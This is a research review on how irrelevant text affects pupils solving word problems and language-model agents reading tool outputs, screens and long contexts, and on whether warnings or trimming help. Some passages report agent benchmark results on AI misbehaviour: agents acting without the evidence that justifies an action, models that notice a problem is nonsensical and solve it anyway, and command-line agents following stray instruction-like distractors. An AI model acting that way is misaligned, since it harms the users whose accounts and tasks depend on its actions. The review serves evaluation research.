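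In one part of the GSM-DC research, a very small model trained only on problems without distractors solved 82% of test problems without distractors and 36% of those with them. It chose the correct quantities in only 41% of the problems with distractors, so most of the new errors came from selecting the wrong information, and few came from bad arithmetic. Sakamoto found a similar pattern in fourth graders.

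This suggests that the models fail to identify which facts are relevant, but a model could also know that a fact is irrelevant and use it anyway. Something similar happens in the answers that Strohmaier and colleagues classified as "noticed", where the model recognises that something is wrong with the problem but solves it regardless. In one, GPT-4.1 remarks that a girl with −3 peaches is unusual and then carries on with the calculation. o3 gave answers of this type to 16% of the nonsensical problems. The similarity is only partial, because the peaches were part of an impossible problem, not an extra fact that the model could have left out.

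A version of the crossing-out test for pupils would show whether models do the same with real distractors. A researcher could ask a model to list the facts in Nora's problem that the shop needs, and separately ask it to solve the problem, so that making the list doesn't affect its calculation.

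## What does irrelevant tool output do to agents?

Irrelevant text can make an agent fail much more often, especially when the text resembles the agent's task. But in most experiments, researchers either put the irrelevant text in the prompt or mixed it with other faults in the tools. In the most direct test, they added irrelevant records to tool results. The agents made more lookups, but the test was too small to show whether the records changed the agents' behavior.

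### Distractors in the prompt

Lee and colleagues built NoisyBench for *Lost in the Noise* by combining 11 existing sets of tasks. Three involve answering questions from retrieved documents, three involve reasoning, and three test for social bias or potentially harmful attitudes. The other two are the simulated shop and airline from τ-bench. Each of the 2,766 examples has a clean version and three others, which add random documents, random chats between other people and a chatbot, or a hard negative.

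The table gives the success rates of three of the seven models on the two agent tasks, in percent.

| Model | Task | Clean | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shop | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Airline | 52.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Shop | 63.9 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 26.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Airline | 53.5 | 26.0 | 36.0 | 38.7 |
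| gpt-oss-120b | Shop | 67.8 | 56.9 | 32.2 | 25.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Airline | 49.2 | 40.2 | 32.0 | 34.0 |

With a hard negative, Gemini's success rate in the shop fell by two thirds, while random documents lowered it by only 4.4 points. All seven models had their lowest shop scores with hard negatives, which fits the finding from word problems that similar facts are the hardest to ignore. In the airline tasks, however, five of the seven models did better with hard negatives than with random chats. But there are only 50 airline tasks, so Gemini's four-point difference amounts to two tasks.

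These scores don't directly measure the effect of irrelevant tool output, because Lee and colleagues put the distractors in the prompt, before the task, rather than in tool results. Most distractors were over 12,000 tokens long. In Nora's case, the agent would have to read many of other people's chats before her message, and would then get an ordinary result when it looked up her account. The effect of irrelevant tool output could be smaller if agents give text in the prompt more weight than a stray database record, or larger if they find text easier to set aside when it comes before the task.

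The random chats are also unusual because they contain requests to a chatbot. When Lee and colleagues put the chats after the task, models tended to answer only the last message. Even with the chats first, some of the performance loss may occur because models confuse which request to answer. That error is closer to following a stray instruction than to using an irrelevant fact.

The effect of the hard negatives in the shop is harder to determine, because Lee and colleagues describe how they made or chose hard negatives for the other nine sets of tasks, but not for the two agent tasks. A similar order from another customer would be irrelevant, but a similar-looking returns policy might contradict the real one. The filtering should have removed distractors that changed the correct answer, but a language model did the filtering and may have missed some, since policies have many exceptions.

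The paper claims that random content alone can make models misaligned, but both of its examples come from the hard-negative condition. In that condition, scores on a multiple-choice test of social bias fell from 94.0% to 60.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0% to 33.7% for DeepSeek R1. Random documents and chats lowered these scores by only 4 to 10 points. Random chats did have a large effect on another test in the group, for survival instinct, where Gemini's score fell from 84.4% to 53.7%. However, a wrong answer after thousands of tokens of unrelated text may reflect ordinary confusion rather than a change in the model's values. The paper's headline drop of up to 80% also calls for caution, because it comes from one small model and depends on how the researchers averaged the 11 scores.

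Lee and colleagues also compared plain models with the same models in an agentic workflow, which let them plan in steps and use tools such as retrievers and calculators. The agentic workflow did better than the plain models when there were no distractors, but worse with every kind of distractor. They suggest that agents rely on whatever is in their context, carry wrong partial conclusions from one step to the next, and call tools repeatedly because of misleading text, which brings in more irrelevant text. All three explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them separately. Deleting the distractors after the first step would be one way to do so. If the errors continued, they would have to come from conclusions the agent had already drawn.

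### Faults in what tools return

AgentNoiseBench addresses the question more directly because it changes the tool outputs. Wang and colleagues studied logs of real interactions between users and agents and sorted the problems into "user noise" and "tool noise". They added both kinds to existing benchmarks and tested 24 models. Only one of their five kinds of tool noise is clearly irrelevant information, as Nora's refund illustrates.

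| Tool noise | Example | Irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Execution failure | The account lookup returns a server error. | No, the agent lacks the facts it needs. |
| Incomplete response | The table has no prices. | No, for the same reason. |
| Erroneous output | The table gives the lamp's price as $81. | No, the price is false and the refund depends on it. |
| Misleading signal | A note wrongly suggests that the shop has already paid the refund. | No, though a misleading note about the bookcase would be. |
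| Redundant information | The lookup adds a year of Nora's browsing history. | Yes. |

A user's message can also contain redundant information, which Wang and colleagues count as user noise. It is much like a distractor in a word problem, since the person asking the question supplies it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, every model scored lower with tool noise than with user noise. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, fell from 81% to 72% with user noise and to 61% with tool noise. But on VitaBench, another benchmark of agents that deal with users, GPT-5.2 fell from 53% to 45% with either kind of noise, and most other models also showed little difference between the two.

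Redundant information was one of the less harmful kinds of tool noise, while execution failures were the most harmful. The researchers think this suggests that agents can filter out some useless content. That is reasonable, since a redundant response still contains everything the agent needs, unlike a failed one.

Wang and colleagues had a language model write the noise instead of randomly sampling it from real tool outputs. They repeatedly revised the model's instructions so that the noise would lower a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the task solvable. The results therefore show how agents cope with difficult noise, and ordinary clutter from a database may do less harm.

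Most models did worst when the noise arrived in the middle of a task. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents are cautious at the start and have few choices left near the end, but in the middle they build confidently on what they have already read. The timing test doesn't isolate redundant information, though, so the result may not hold for irrelevant text on its own.

Models that reason at length had no general advantage over models that don't, and in most settings they lost a larger share of their clean score. Wang and colleagues read the reasoning and found that models treated noise as an important clue and built elaborate explanations around it. Some models did the same on the simple counting questions in the previous section.

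### Extra lookups

The most direct evidence about irrelevant records comes from SafeActBench, a benchmark of 656 cases. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test whether agents establish the necessary facts before taking a consequential action. For example, before refunding a duplicate charge, an agent must confirm that the charge is a duplicate, that the shop's rules allow a refund and that the amount is right. Looking up a different charge doesn't count, even if the amounts match.

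In one experiment, the researchers took 43 cases that called for a single action. They gave the agent a package of relevant tool responses, either alone or with irrelevant records added. They ran this comparison once with all the evidence available and once with a decisive record withheld. Without that record, the agent should not act, because it can't establish that the action is justified. The table shows how the irrelevant records changed the average number of lookups and, in percentage points, the share of runs in which the agent acted.

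| Model | Evidence | Change in lookups | Change in acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Complete | +1.65 | −2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Record withheld | +1.02 | +4.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Complete | +0.67 | −2.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Record withheld | +1.19 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Complete | +0.33 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Record withheld | +1.02 | +9.3 |

When the decisive record was withheld, irrelevant records led all three models to make about one extra lookup per run, more than chance can easily explain. When the evidence was complete, the increase was clear for DeepSeek and GLM but not for Qwen. None of the changes in how often the models acted was distinguishable from zero.

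That doesn't show that the agents' decisions were unaffected. Each comparison covered only 42 or 43 cases, so the increases of 4.7, 4.8 and 9.3 points are net changes of two, two and four cases. If irrelevant records changed the decision in a fifth of the cases, some one way and some the other, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 points either way. The true increase would have to be about 19 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the experiment could easily miss an agent taking ten more unjustified actions in every hundred runs. All three changes were harmful, which is a reason to repeat the experiment with more cases. But they are weaker evidence than three separate studies would be, because the models faced the same cases.

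The extra lookups add work even if decisions stay the same. The benchmark's single-action cases require about six and a half lookups on average, so one more is a noticeable increase. A success rate doesn't measure this extra work. More checking can be sensible when a record is missing, but here it didn't make the agents noticeably more likely to hold back. The counts also include lookups made after the agent had acted, so some came too late to inform the decision.

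The main benchmark included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but this experiment did not. It therefore tested some fairly recent models but not the strongest, and companies have released stronger ones since.

### The cost of using tools

An agent may do worse than a model without tools even when there are no distractors. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models grade-school word problems with several kinds of added text. The models reasoned step by step without tools in one condition and worked as agents with a calculator in the other. The table gives their percentage accuracy on the original problems and on versions with added text about similar people or things, which was among the hardest kinds of distractor.

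| Model | Method | Clean | With distractor | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Plain reasoning | 93.2 | 89.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Agent | 75.4 | 76.6 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Plain reasoning | 94.0 | 89.4 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent | 77.6 | 73.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Plain reasoning | 91.0 | 81.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Agent | 51.2 | 48.0 | 3.2 |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, the agents were already 16 to 40 points behind on the clean problems, and the distractors slightly narrowed the gap. Irrelevant text therefore wasn't the main reason the agents did worse, though Zhang and colleagues present the results as evidence that tools can fail to help when the input contains distractors.

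Zhang and colleagues traced the loss by adding one part of the agent's set-up at a time. On average across the clean problems and the versions with added text, GPT-4.1 mini got 90.7% right with plain reasoning. It got 86.8% when it had to write in the tool-calling format but had no tools, 48.8% with a dummy tool that returned nothing useful, and 76.6% with a working calculator. The researchers call the loss from the tool-calling procedure a *tool-use tax* and argue that the calculator helped too little to offset it.

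The dummy tool probably makes the tax look too large, because a model may rely on a calculator and make mistakes when the calculator returns nothing. The net loss of 14 points isn't inflated in this way, but it varies by task. On questions that required combining facts from several texts, the agents lost only 0.6 to 2.5 points.

The tax can't explain the reversal in NoisyBench, where the agentic workflow did better than the plain model until Lee and colleagues added distractors. But it shows why a comparison between an agent and a plain model needs both to be tested without distractors as well. The tax matters less for tasks like Nora's refund, because an agent has to look up her account to find out what she paid.

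A tool can sometimes make a model's answers worse even when the model doesn't use it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) compares models' answers to the same questions with and without access to a related but unnecessary tool. With the tool available, models sometimes failed to answer questions that they had answered correctly without it.

### Is the problem irrelevance or length?

Irrelevant tool output also lengthens the context, which may lower performance whatever the text is about. Researchers call the decline in performance as the context grows *context rot*. *CORVUS* (2026), a paper on coding agents, summarises evidence that models often overlook information in the middle of long prompts, and that length can lower performance even when a model retrieves the right information.

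Agents' contexts can become very long. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3-Coder-Next used an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per software problem. The total presumably counts much of the text many times, because agents usually reread their earlier work at every step. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came within a longer history of interactions, even though the relevant information was still in the context.

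In ordinary use, though, an agent with a longer context has usually taken more steps, and each step is another chance to make a mistake. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separates the effects of context length and number of steps by comparing agents whose context was normal, compressed or padded with extra text, on tasks of 2 to 32 steps. Each time the number of steps doubled, the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), fell by 0.44 with the normal context, 0.40 with padding and 0.69 with compression.

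For example, an agent that succeeds on 80% of two-step tasks would, after four doublings to 32 steps, succeed on about 41% with the normal slope, 45% with the padded slope and 20% with the compressed one. The difference between the normal and padded slopes could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the number of dependent steps, rather than the length of the context, causes the decline.

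That conclusion applies to how quickly performance falls as tasks get longer. Agents with padded contexts still did worse than those with normal contexts at every task length, but the harm from the extra text didn't clearly grow with the number of steps. This is evidence against the idea that irrelevant text is the main reason agents fail at long tasks.

The content of the extra text matters as well as its length. Lee and colleagues mixed different kinds of distractor while keeping their total length constant, and found that mixtures did more harm than any single kind. They also found that models reasoned for longer when a distractor was more similar to the question, but not when it was just longer. A long server log may therefore do less harm to an agent than a short record that resembles the one it needs.

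An agent's own failed attempts can also clutter its context. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four large open models that searched the web or a collection of documents for answers to difficult questions. As the context grew, but long before it was full, the models increasingly gave up or gave a wrong answer while expressing uncertainty about it. On the BrowseComp benchmark, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended in one of these two ways. Telling the model to continue, up to twice per run, lowered the figure only to 57.8%.

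Xia and colleagues also classified each step by whether the model was struggling, meaning it was making repeated failed attempts or no progress. Inconclusive endings were more common in runs with more struggling, even among runs of similar length, and in longer runs, even among runs with similar amounts of struggling. Hard questions could explain part of this, because they cause both failed searches and failed answers. But models also often gave up or guessed when they failed at questions they solved in most of their other attempts, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

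Failed searches still have some relevance, because an agent can learn from them where not to look again, but the pages they returned may be of no further use.

### Clutter on a screen

Some agents operate a computer or phone by looking at the screen and choosing where to click or type. The screen is their tool output, and it often shows things unrelated to the task. *Caution for the Environment* (2024) tests such agents with harmless pop-ups, search results, recommendations and chat messages, and classes each action as correct, distracted or invalid. If Nora asked an agent to buy a lamp and it clicked on a recommended rug, the action would count as distracted. The share of distracted actions is a form of distractor uptake, measured at a single step.

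Agents that receive the screen as text seem to resist such clutter better. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) froze tasks just after a pop-up had appeared and asked models for the next action. The models received the pop-ups, which were advertisements, surveys or notifications, in a text description of the screen. The pop-ups misled Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 15.0% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 8.2%, and each of the 11 other models in at most 2.1%.

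Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models may notice more and so be slightly easier to distract. Their results don't support this well, since GPT-4o was never misled and Gemini 2.5 Flash was misled only 2.1% of the time. Something particular to the two Claude models is at least as likely an explanation. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because a language model judged the actions, and its scores matched human scores only about three quarters of the time across all the benchmark's error types.

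The contrast with agents that see images comes from studies that used different models and different pop-ups. A fair comparison would show the same model the same pop-up both as text and as an image. A pop-up in an image may also cover a button that the agent needs, and it is then relevant because closing it is part of the task. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026) includes both notification banners and requests for permission to use phone functions. An agent can usually ignore a banner, but it may have to answer a permission request before it can continue.

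### How one distractor can spread

A pupil who adds the delivery charge to Nora's refund makes one wrong calculation. An agent's mistake can change what it reads next, and that can lead to further mistakes. In an invented example, the agent looks up Nora's account and sees the three orders:

1. It notices the $6 delivery charge on the bookcase and wrongly concludes that Nora paid it for the lamps.
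2. It searches the shop's policies for rules on refunding delivery and finds several pages about late parcels, damaged furniture and couriers.
3. One of the pages says that customers can reclaim delivery charges on faulty goods, so the agent looks up the bookcase's delivery record to check for damage.
4. Most of what it has read since the first lookup is now about delivery. It refunds $24.

The delivery charge was the only irrelevant information at the start. The agent's searches brought in the rest, and each search made sense given the mistake before it. Deleting the charge after step 1 wouldn't necessarily help, because the wrong conclusion would still be in the agent's notes. The main difference from a distractor in a word problem is that an agent's mistakes can add irrelevant information, while the amount in a word problem stays the same however badly the solver misunderstands it.

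Some steps in this chain have stronger evidence than others. The experiment by Lin and colleagues shows that irrelevant records can cause extra lookups. It also suggests that these extra lookups often don't lead to many more, since the total increase, including any follow-on lookups, was only about one per run. But the benchmark limited how many lookups an agent could make, which may have stopped some chains early. The idea that agents carry wrong partial conclusions from step to step is still only a proposed explanation for the results in NoisyBench.

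*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly how early text can affect a whole run. The agents answered questions by searching a set of Wikipedia-like pages, and the researchers controlled what each search returned. The table gives the results for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. F1 scores measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one, from 0 to 100.

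| What the searches returned | F1 |
|---|---|
| The right pages | 44.8 |
| A misleading page early on, then the right pages | 39.1 |
| No evidence | 22.3 |
| Pages on related but wrong topics | 9.5 |
| Shuffled passages from other pages | 4.7 |

In the last two rows, the wrong pages replaced the ones the agent needed, so these rows don't isolate the effect of irrelevant text. But the agent that got no evidence also lacked the needed pages and did much better, so the wrong pages did harm beyond the loss of the right ones. Apparently, the agent relied on them instead of on what it already knew.

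The second row is more encouraging, since an early misleading page lowered the score by only 5.7 points when the agent could still find the right pages later. But in another comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that replacing only the first search result accounted for a large share of the damage to the same model. The two results are hard to reconcile, unless the agent was less likely to find the right pages afterward in the second case. A single bad result harmed GPT-4o much less, but it too failed when the bad results continued.

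Zhang and colleagues could often predict failure from the first search alone. They trained a simple statistical model on features such as how many words the question shared with the returned page. Given one run that later failed and one that succeeded, the model gave the failing run the higher risk about 80% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B. When they left out the shuffled passages, which were the easiest to spot, the figure was still about 75%. In Nora's case, a search for delivery rules would be a warning sign, because she had asked only about a lamp.

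## Does being told to ignore irrelevant content help?

Telling learners exactly which content to ignore helps a good deal, at least in experiments with lessons. A general warning that some content may be irrelevant helps less, and sometimes not at all. Language models show a similar difference, but the evidence is less clear.

Three kinds of instruction are easy to confuse. In the problem about Nora's lamps, a *general warning* would be "Some of this information may not be needed." A *notice* would name the irrelevant content, as in "The $6 delivery charge is irrelevant." A *goal* given in advance would describe what to look for, such as the price of the lamp Nora is returning.

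The notice tells the solver which information is irrelevant, but after a general warning, a pupil still has to work out which number to leave out. In Ng's experiments, difficulty with that judgement went with larger losses. A notice may therefore work because it removes the need for this judgement, which would also explain why a general warning does little.

### Naming what to ignore

In *Are seductive details seductive only when you think they are relevant?*, Eitel, Bender and Renkl (2018) gave each of 86 people a lesson without seductive details, with them, or with them and a notice that they were irrelevant. Only the group that got the details without the notice learned less than the group that got no details. Extraneous cognitive load helped to explain the harm, but feeling short of time did not. The groups averaged fewer than 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest loss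 among those who got the notice.

A notice might stop working once learners are tired and less willing to control their attention. *Seductive details do their damage also in longer learning sessions* (Bender, Renkl and Eitel, 2021) tested this using the same three conditions with 194 students in a five-chapter digital chemistry unit. The details harmed students who had no notice, both overall and in the final part of the session. The researchers traced the late harm to a loss of positive feeling, so students may come to dislike the extra material as well as be distracted by it.

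In the lightning experiment by Kienitz and colleagues, one group read before the lesson that the photographs of lightning's consequences were not relevant to the learning objective and would not come up in the test. People given this notice recalled an average of 2.48 of nine ideas, compared with 1.77 for people who saw the same details without it. This gain of about 0.45 standard deviations made up 90% of the recall lost to the details. People given the notice also rated the details as less relevant (2.61 against 3.49 on a five-point scale) and reported spending less of their time on them (17% against 22%).

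Besides calling the details irrelevant, this notice said what the test would cover, and a red frame marked the text to learn. The group that read only that the details were a separate topic had the same frame and recalled 2.09 ideas. The gap between 2.48 and 2.09 could easily be due to chance, so it is uncertain how much the statement of irrelevance added.

The notice made no difference to transfer scores, but the details had not significantly lowered those scores even without it. So the experiment can't show whether a notice protects understanding as well as memory. This limitation matters for word problems, which depend less on memory.

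A notice could also backfire by drawing attention to what it names. *Warning Readers to Avoid Irrelevant Information: When Being Vague Might Be Valuable* (Peshkam, Mensink and Putnam, 2011) studied such instructions in two experiments. In the lightning experiment, however, people who got the notice said they spent less time on the details, so any attention it drew to them was outweighed by its benefit.

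### Saying what to look for

In *The effect of task relevance instructions on memory for text*, 102 undergraduates read a text with seductive details and then wrote down what they remembered. Before reading, some got questions about the main ideas and some got questions about the seductive details, while the rest just read for understanding. Those with questions about the main ideas recalled the main ideas best.

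Everyone in this experiment read the irrelevant details, so the experiment doesn't show that the questions made those details less harmful. Questions about the main ideas would probably improve memory for those ideas even in a text without irrelevant details. The learning objectives in Tislar and Steelman's experiment also gave students a goal in advance, and they did not protect students. The evidence that goals help is therefore weaker than the evidence that notices help.

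Bae and colleagues gave a similar instruction to models that take images, telling them to reason only from the visible features of the object in question. The models then described fewer features of the distractors and answered more accurately. But the main object in a photograph is usually obvious, so the instruction was easy to follow. "Use only the records that bear on the refund" would be harder to apply to Nora's account, because the agent would first have to work out which records those are.

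The goal in a word problem is its question, which usually comes last, but an agent normally gets the user's request before the tool outputs. Lee and colleagues recommend putting the question after any retrieved text, because models seemed to lose track of the question while reading long distractors. Repeating the request after a long tool output would be an easy way to combine the two orders, and researchers could test it directly.

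### General warnings

The evidence on general warnings to pupils is indirect. The Colorado Department of Education summarises research in which pupils were asked questions such as how warm the water will be if you mix a jug at 80°F with one at 40°F. Most pupils calculated an answer without considering whether it was realistic. Warning them that "these problems are not as easy as they look" did not significantly help. But both temperatures are needed here, and the warning doesn't mention irrelevant information. A pupil told that some numbers were unnecessary might well do better.

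Instructions can also have side effects. In *The consistency effect in word problem solving is effectively reduced*, de Koning, Boonen and van der Schoot (2017) found that verbal instruction reduced errors on problems with misleading wording, but performance fell on some problems where the wording was not misleading. The benefit also didn't transfer significantly to other tasks. The solvers may have learned to distrust the wording in general, without getting much better at telling when it misleads. Similarly, a pupil who is wary of irrelevant numbers might start leaving out necessary ones.

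The first test of a general warning on language models is now mainly of historical interest. Shi and colleagues began the prompt by telling the model to solve grade-school math problems, then added, "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." Without that sentence, the opening made no significant difference. The table shows Codex's percentage accuracy on problems with a distractor and how much of the original drop in accuracy the instruction recovered.

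| Prompt | Without instruction | With instruction | Share of drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steps | 72.4 | 77.8 | 24% |
| Subproblems | 77.5 | 80.6 | 19% |
| Python program | 54.4 | 56.7 | 8% |
| No example | 29.0 | 30.5 | 10% |

The instruction helped with every prompt, but at least three quarters of the drop caused by distractors remained. With the ordinary prompt, the share of problems that Codex solved no matter which distractor was added rose from 6% to 15%. On football reports that naturally contain facts irrelevant to the question, the instruction raised two models' scores by 1.0 to 2.6 points. It didn't seem to make Codex discard necessary information, since accuracy on a wider set of ordinary problems changed by less than two points in either direction.

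Sampling 20 solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer worked better than telling Codex to ignore irrelevant content. Shi and colleagues found that this method raised accuracy to 88.1% with the ordinary prompt, which doesn't mention irrelevance. Many of Codex's errors were therefore slips that it didn't repeat in most of its attempts.

### When the model names the irrelevant facts itself

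Wu, Shen and Jiang (2024), in *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions*, argued that the general instruction was too vague, because it doesn't specify what to ignore. In one of their examples, Steve is 5 feet 6 inches tall and grows 6 inches, and Mary is 5 feet tall. The question is how tall Steve is in inches, and the answer is 72. Their method has three steps:

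1. A program splits the problem into facts with at most one quantity each. It measures how similar in meaning each fact is to the question and, on average, to the other facts. If either similarity is below 0.5, the fact becomes a suspect. Here the suspects are Steve's growth and Mary's height.
2. A language model receives the problem and judges whether each suspect is relevant to solving it. This step should clear Steve's growth, which the similarity measure wrongly flagged.
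3. The written verdicts go in front of the problem, with an instruction to ignore the irrelevant facts. The model then solves it.

Wu and colleagues compared this method with the general instruction on two sets of GSM-IC problems. They used text-davinci-003, which is the GPT-3.5 model that Shi and colleagues had tested, and the later GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives accuracy in percent for prompts without worked examples.

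| Model | Problems | No instruction | General instruction | Verdicts on each suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | Two steps | 70.7 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | More steps | 62.5 | 64.3 | 71.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Two steps | 87.0 | 89.2 | 92.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | More steps | 82.0 | 84.4 | 88.6 |

In three of the four rows, the general instruction produced less than half the gain of the specific verdicts, as the hypothesis predicts. The exception is the first row, where it produced 11.7 of the 14.0 points. In short problems, text-davinci-003 could apparently identify the relevant facts but often didn't do so without a reminder. A general warning may therefore be enough for solvers that can judge relevance but don't do so unprompted.

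The verdicts may also help for reasons unrelated to distractors. According to Wu and colleagues, the problems in the SingleEq set contain no irrelevant facts. Yet the method raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on them from 90.3% to 97.8%, a larger gain than on either set with distractors. Much of the improvement may come from reading the problem again and writing about it. A fair control would have the model write an equally long comment on each fact without judging its relevance.

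In the lightning experiment, the notice came from researchers who knew the answer, whereas here the verdicts came from a language model that had only the problem to go on, apparently the same one that then solved it. If so, the verdicts added no outside knowledge. The model could judge relevance as a separate task but didn't reliably use that judgement while solving. The hypothesis therefore needs a small change to say that relevance must be judged explicitly before solving starts, but that the solver can do the judging.

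A wrong verdict does less damage if the facts stay in the text. When Wu and colleagues instead deleted the facts judged irrelevant, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 89.2% and 84.8% on the two sets, about four points lower than when it was given both the facts and the verdicts. They attribute the drop to deleting facts that had been wrongly judged irrelevant.

### Newer tests of prompting

More recent results give little reason to rely on prompts. Lee and colleagues tested prompting on three open models in NoisyBench. Qwen3-4B's average score fell by 2.7% with random documents and 6.2% with random chats, and rose by 2.0% with hard negatives. These are relative changes, and the largest was a drop from 34.8 to 32.6. The average for a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, changed by less than 2% with every kind of distractor.

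For the third model, a small version of DeepSeek R1, the average more than doubled with hard negatives, from 6.3 to 14.4. This increase overstates the model's improvement because Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the lowest scores. The model's success rate in the simulated shop rose from 0.8% to 3.5%, and that change alone would have lifted the average to about 14.

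Telling the model to ignore irrelevant content didn't reliably help with the agent tasks either. In tests with random chats, Qwen3-30B-A3B's success rate with this instruction fell from 39.8% to 32.1% on the shop tasks but rose from 37.1% to 38.2% on the airline tasks.

But the prompt followed a format meant to help models find and combine information in a large collection of documents, so it was more than a simple warning. If nothing in the collection is relevant, such a format could encourage a model to search for something to use. In one example, the question was who is incompetent, and the correct answer was that this isn't known. The model went through the random documents one by one and dismissed most of them. It then reached a book that described a public figure as incompetent, and concluded that the answer was "poor people". The NoisyBench results are evidence against this kind of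 prompt more than against warnings in general.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tests this more directly, using distractors that describe situations that should have no bearing on a moral judgement. Instructing models to ignore this context did not consistently reduce its influence, and increased it for two small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. In a separate test with reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B's reasoning addressed whether the user's earlier experience with a roommate might affect a decision. If a model's reasoning treats the distractor as relevant, a general instruction to ignore irrelevant content won't make the model leave it out.

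An instruction can also replace one kind of error with another. *When Tools Get in the Way* tested an instruction telling models that tools are optional and that they should answer from their own knowledge when the tools don't fit the question. This substantially helped the models most affected by unnecessary tools, but it could also discourage models from using a tool they needed. The instruction concerned tools, not their outputs, but a warning about irrelevant records could have a similar drawback if it led an agent to ignore facts it needs along with the distractors.

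### Who writes the notice for an agent?

The researchers who wrote the notices for learners knew what was irrelevant because they had chosen the seductive details themselves. When an agent looks up a live account, nobody has that knowledge. A developer can't put "ignore the bookcase" in the shop agent's instructions, because the next customer may be returning a bookcase. Ignoring whole types of information is risky too. In *LedgerAgent*'s tablet example, an inconspicuous payment field determined which refund the shop could make.

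To get the benefit that learners got from a notice, an agent therefore needs a component that reads both the request and the records and selects the relevant records. This could be a second model, or the same model in a separate step, as in Wu and colleagues' method.

Such a component will make mistakes. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) describes a test in which none of the available tools suited the request. Leading models correctly called no tool 80.2% of the time on average, and error rates among open models reached 37.5%. Judging tools differs from judging records, but both require a model to reject something that is available and looks usable.

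Judging relevance is also hardest where a notice would be most useful. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested agents that work through a computer's command line. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, resisted 88% of distractors that contained nothing specific to the task, 68% of those that matched only the surrounding workspace, and 50% of those closely related to the task. These distractors are closer to instructions than Nora's bookcase is, because agents could follow them as if they were part of the job. Still, the trend matches the results on word problems, where similar facts were the hardest to ignore.

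A simple calculation shows how accurate the component has to be. Let D be the accuracy drop that distractors cause, and r the share of it that a notice removes. Let m be the share of runs in which the notice wrongly dismisses a record the agent needs, and h the share of those runs that fail as a result. If the agent would otherwise have succeeded in those runs, the notice changes accuracy by about

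rD − mh.

In an invented example, distractors lower an agent's score by 20 points, and a notice marking records as irrelevant removes 90% of that drop, a gain of 18 points. If the notice wrongly marks a needed record in 5% of runs and the agent always obeys, the agent loses 5 points, for a net gain of 13. If distractors lowered the score by only 4 points, the same notice would add 3.6 points and remove 5, so the agent would do better without it. Keeping the marked records in the context should reduce the loss from wrong markings, because the agent can still use a record that turns out to matter.

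The drop in accuracy varies widely between agents and tasks. In *LEGION* (2026), agents investigate attacks on a simulated company by searching its records. When the researchers tripled the rate of harmless red herrings, the agents' results did not change significantly. The original version already contained some red herrings, so this comparison doesn't measure the full drop. But for an agent that handles extra distractors this well, even an occasionally wrong notice could do more harm than good.

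## Does removing or marking content help?

Removing irrelevant content helps when the choice of what to remove is based on what the task requires. Whoever writes a lesson usually knows this, but the components that trim an agent's context often lack that information, and some select text only by its age. Such trimming can halve an agent's running costs, but it doesn't reliably raise the success rate and sometimes deletes facts the agent still needs.

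### Editing for learners

According to the *coherence principle*, people learn more from a lesson that leaves out whatever its goal doesn't require. *Signaling* keeps everything but marks the important parts, for example with headings, arrows, underlining or vocal emphasis. Mayer's *Research-Based Principles for Designing Multimedia Instruction* (2023) reports that the coherence principle held in 18 of 19 tests, with a median effect size of d = 0.86, and that signaling helped in 26 of 28 tests, with a median of d = 0.70.

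Those figures are probably too high for ordinary lessons. They are unweighted medians from experiments by Mayer and his collaborators. *Multimedia Design for Learning* (Noetel, Griffith and colleagues, 2022) criticises an earlier set of Mayer's estimates for using the same method. Experiments on removing seductive details also make the same comparison as experiments on adding them, between lessons with and without the details. The 2026 meta-analysis that put the harm of including them at 0.16 standard deviations therefore puts the benefit of leaving them out at 0.16, less than a fifth of Mayer's figure.

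The pooled estimate for signaling is lower than Mayer's too. Richter, Scheiter and Eitel (2016), in *Signaling text-picture relations in multimedia learning*, combined results from 2,464 participants and found an effect of r = 0.17 on comprehension and transfer. For groups of equal size, this converts to

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) ≈ 0.35,

which is half of Mayer's median. The benefit went mainly to learners who knew little about the subject. Noetel and colleagues still rank signaling among the most useful design principles, after an overview of 29 reviews covering 1,189 studies, and they find robust evidence for removing seductive details. Both methods work, but the gains are modest.

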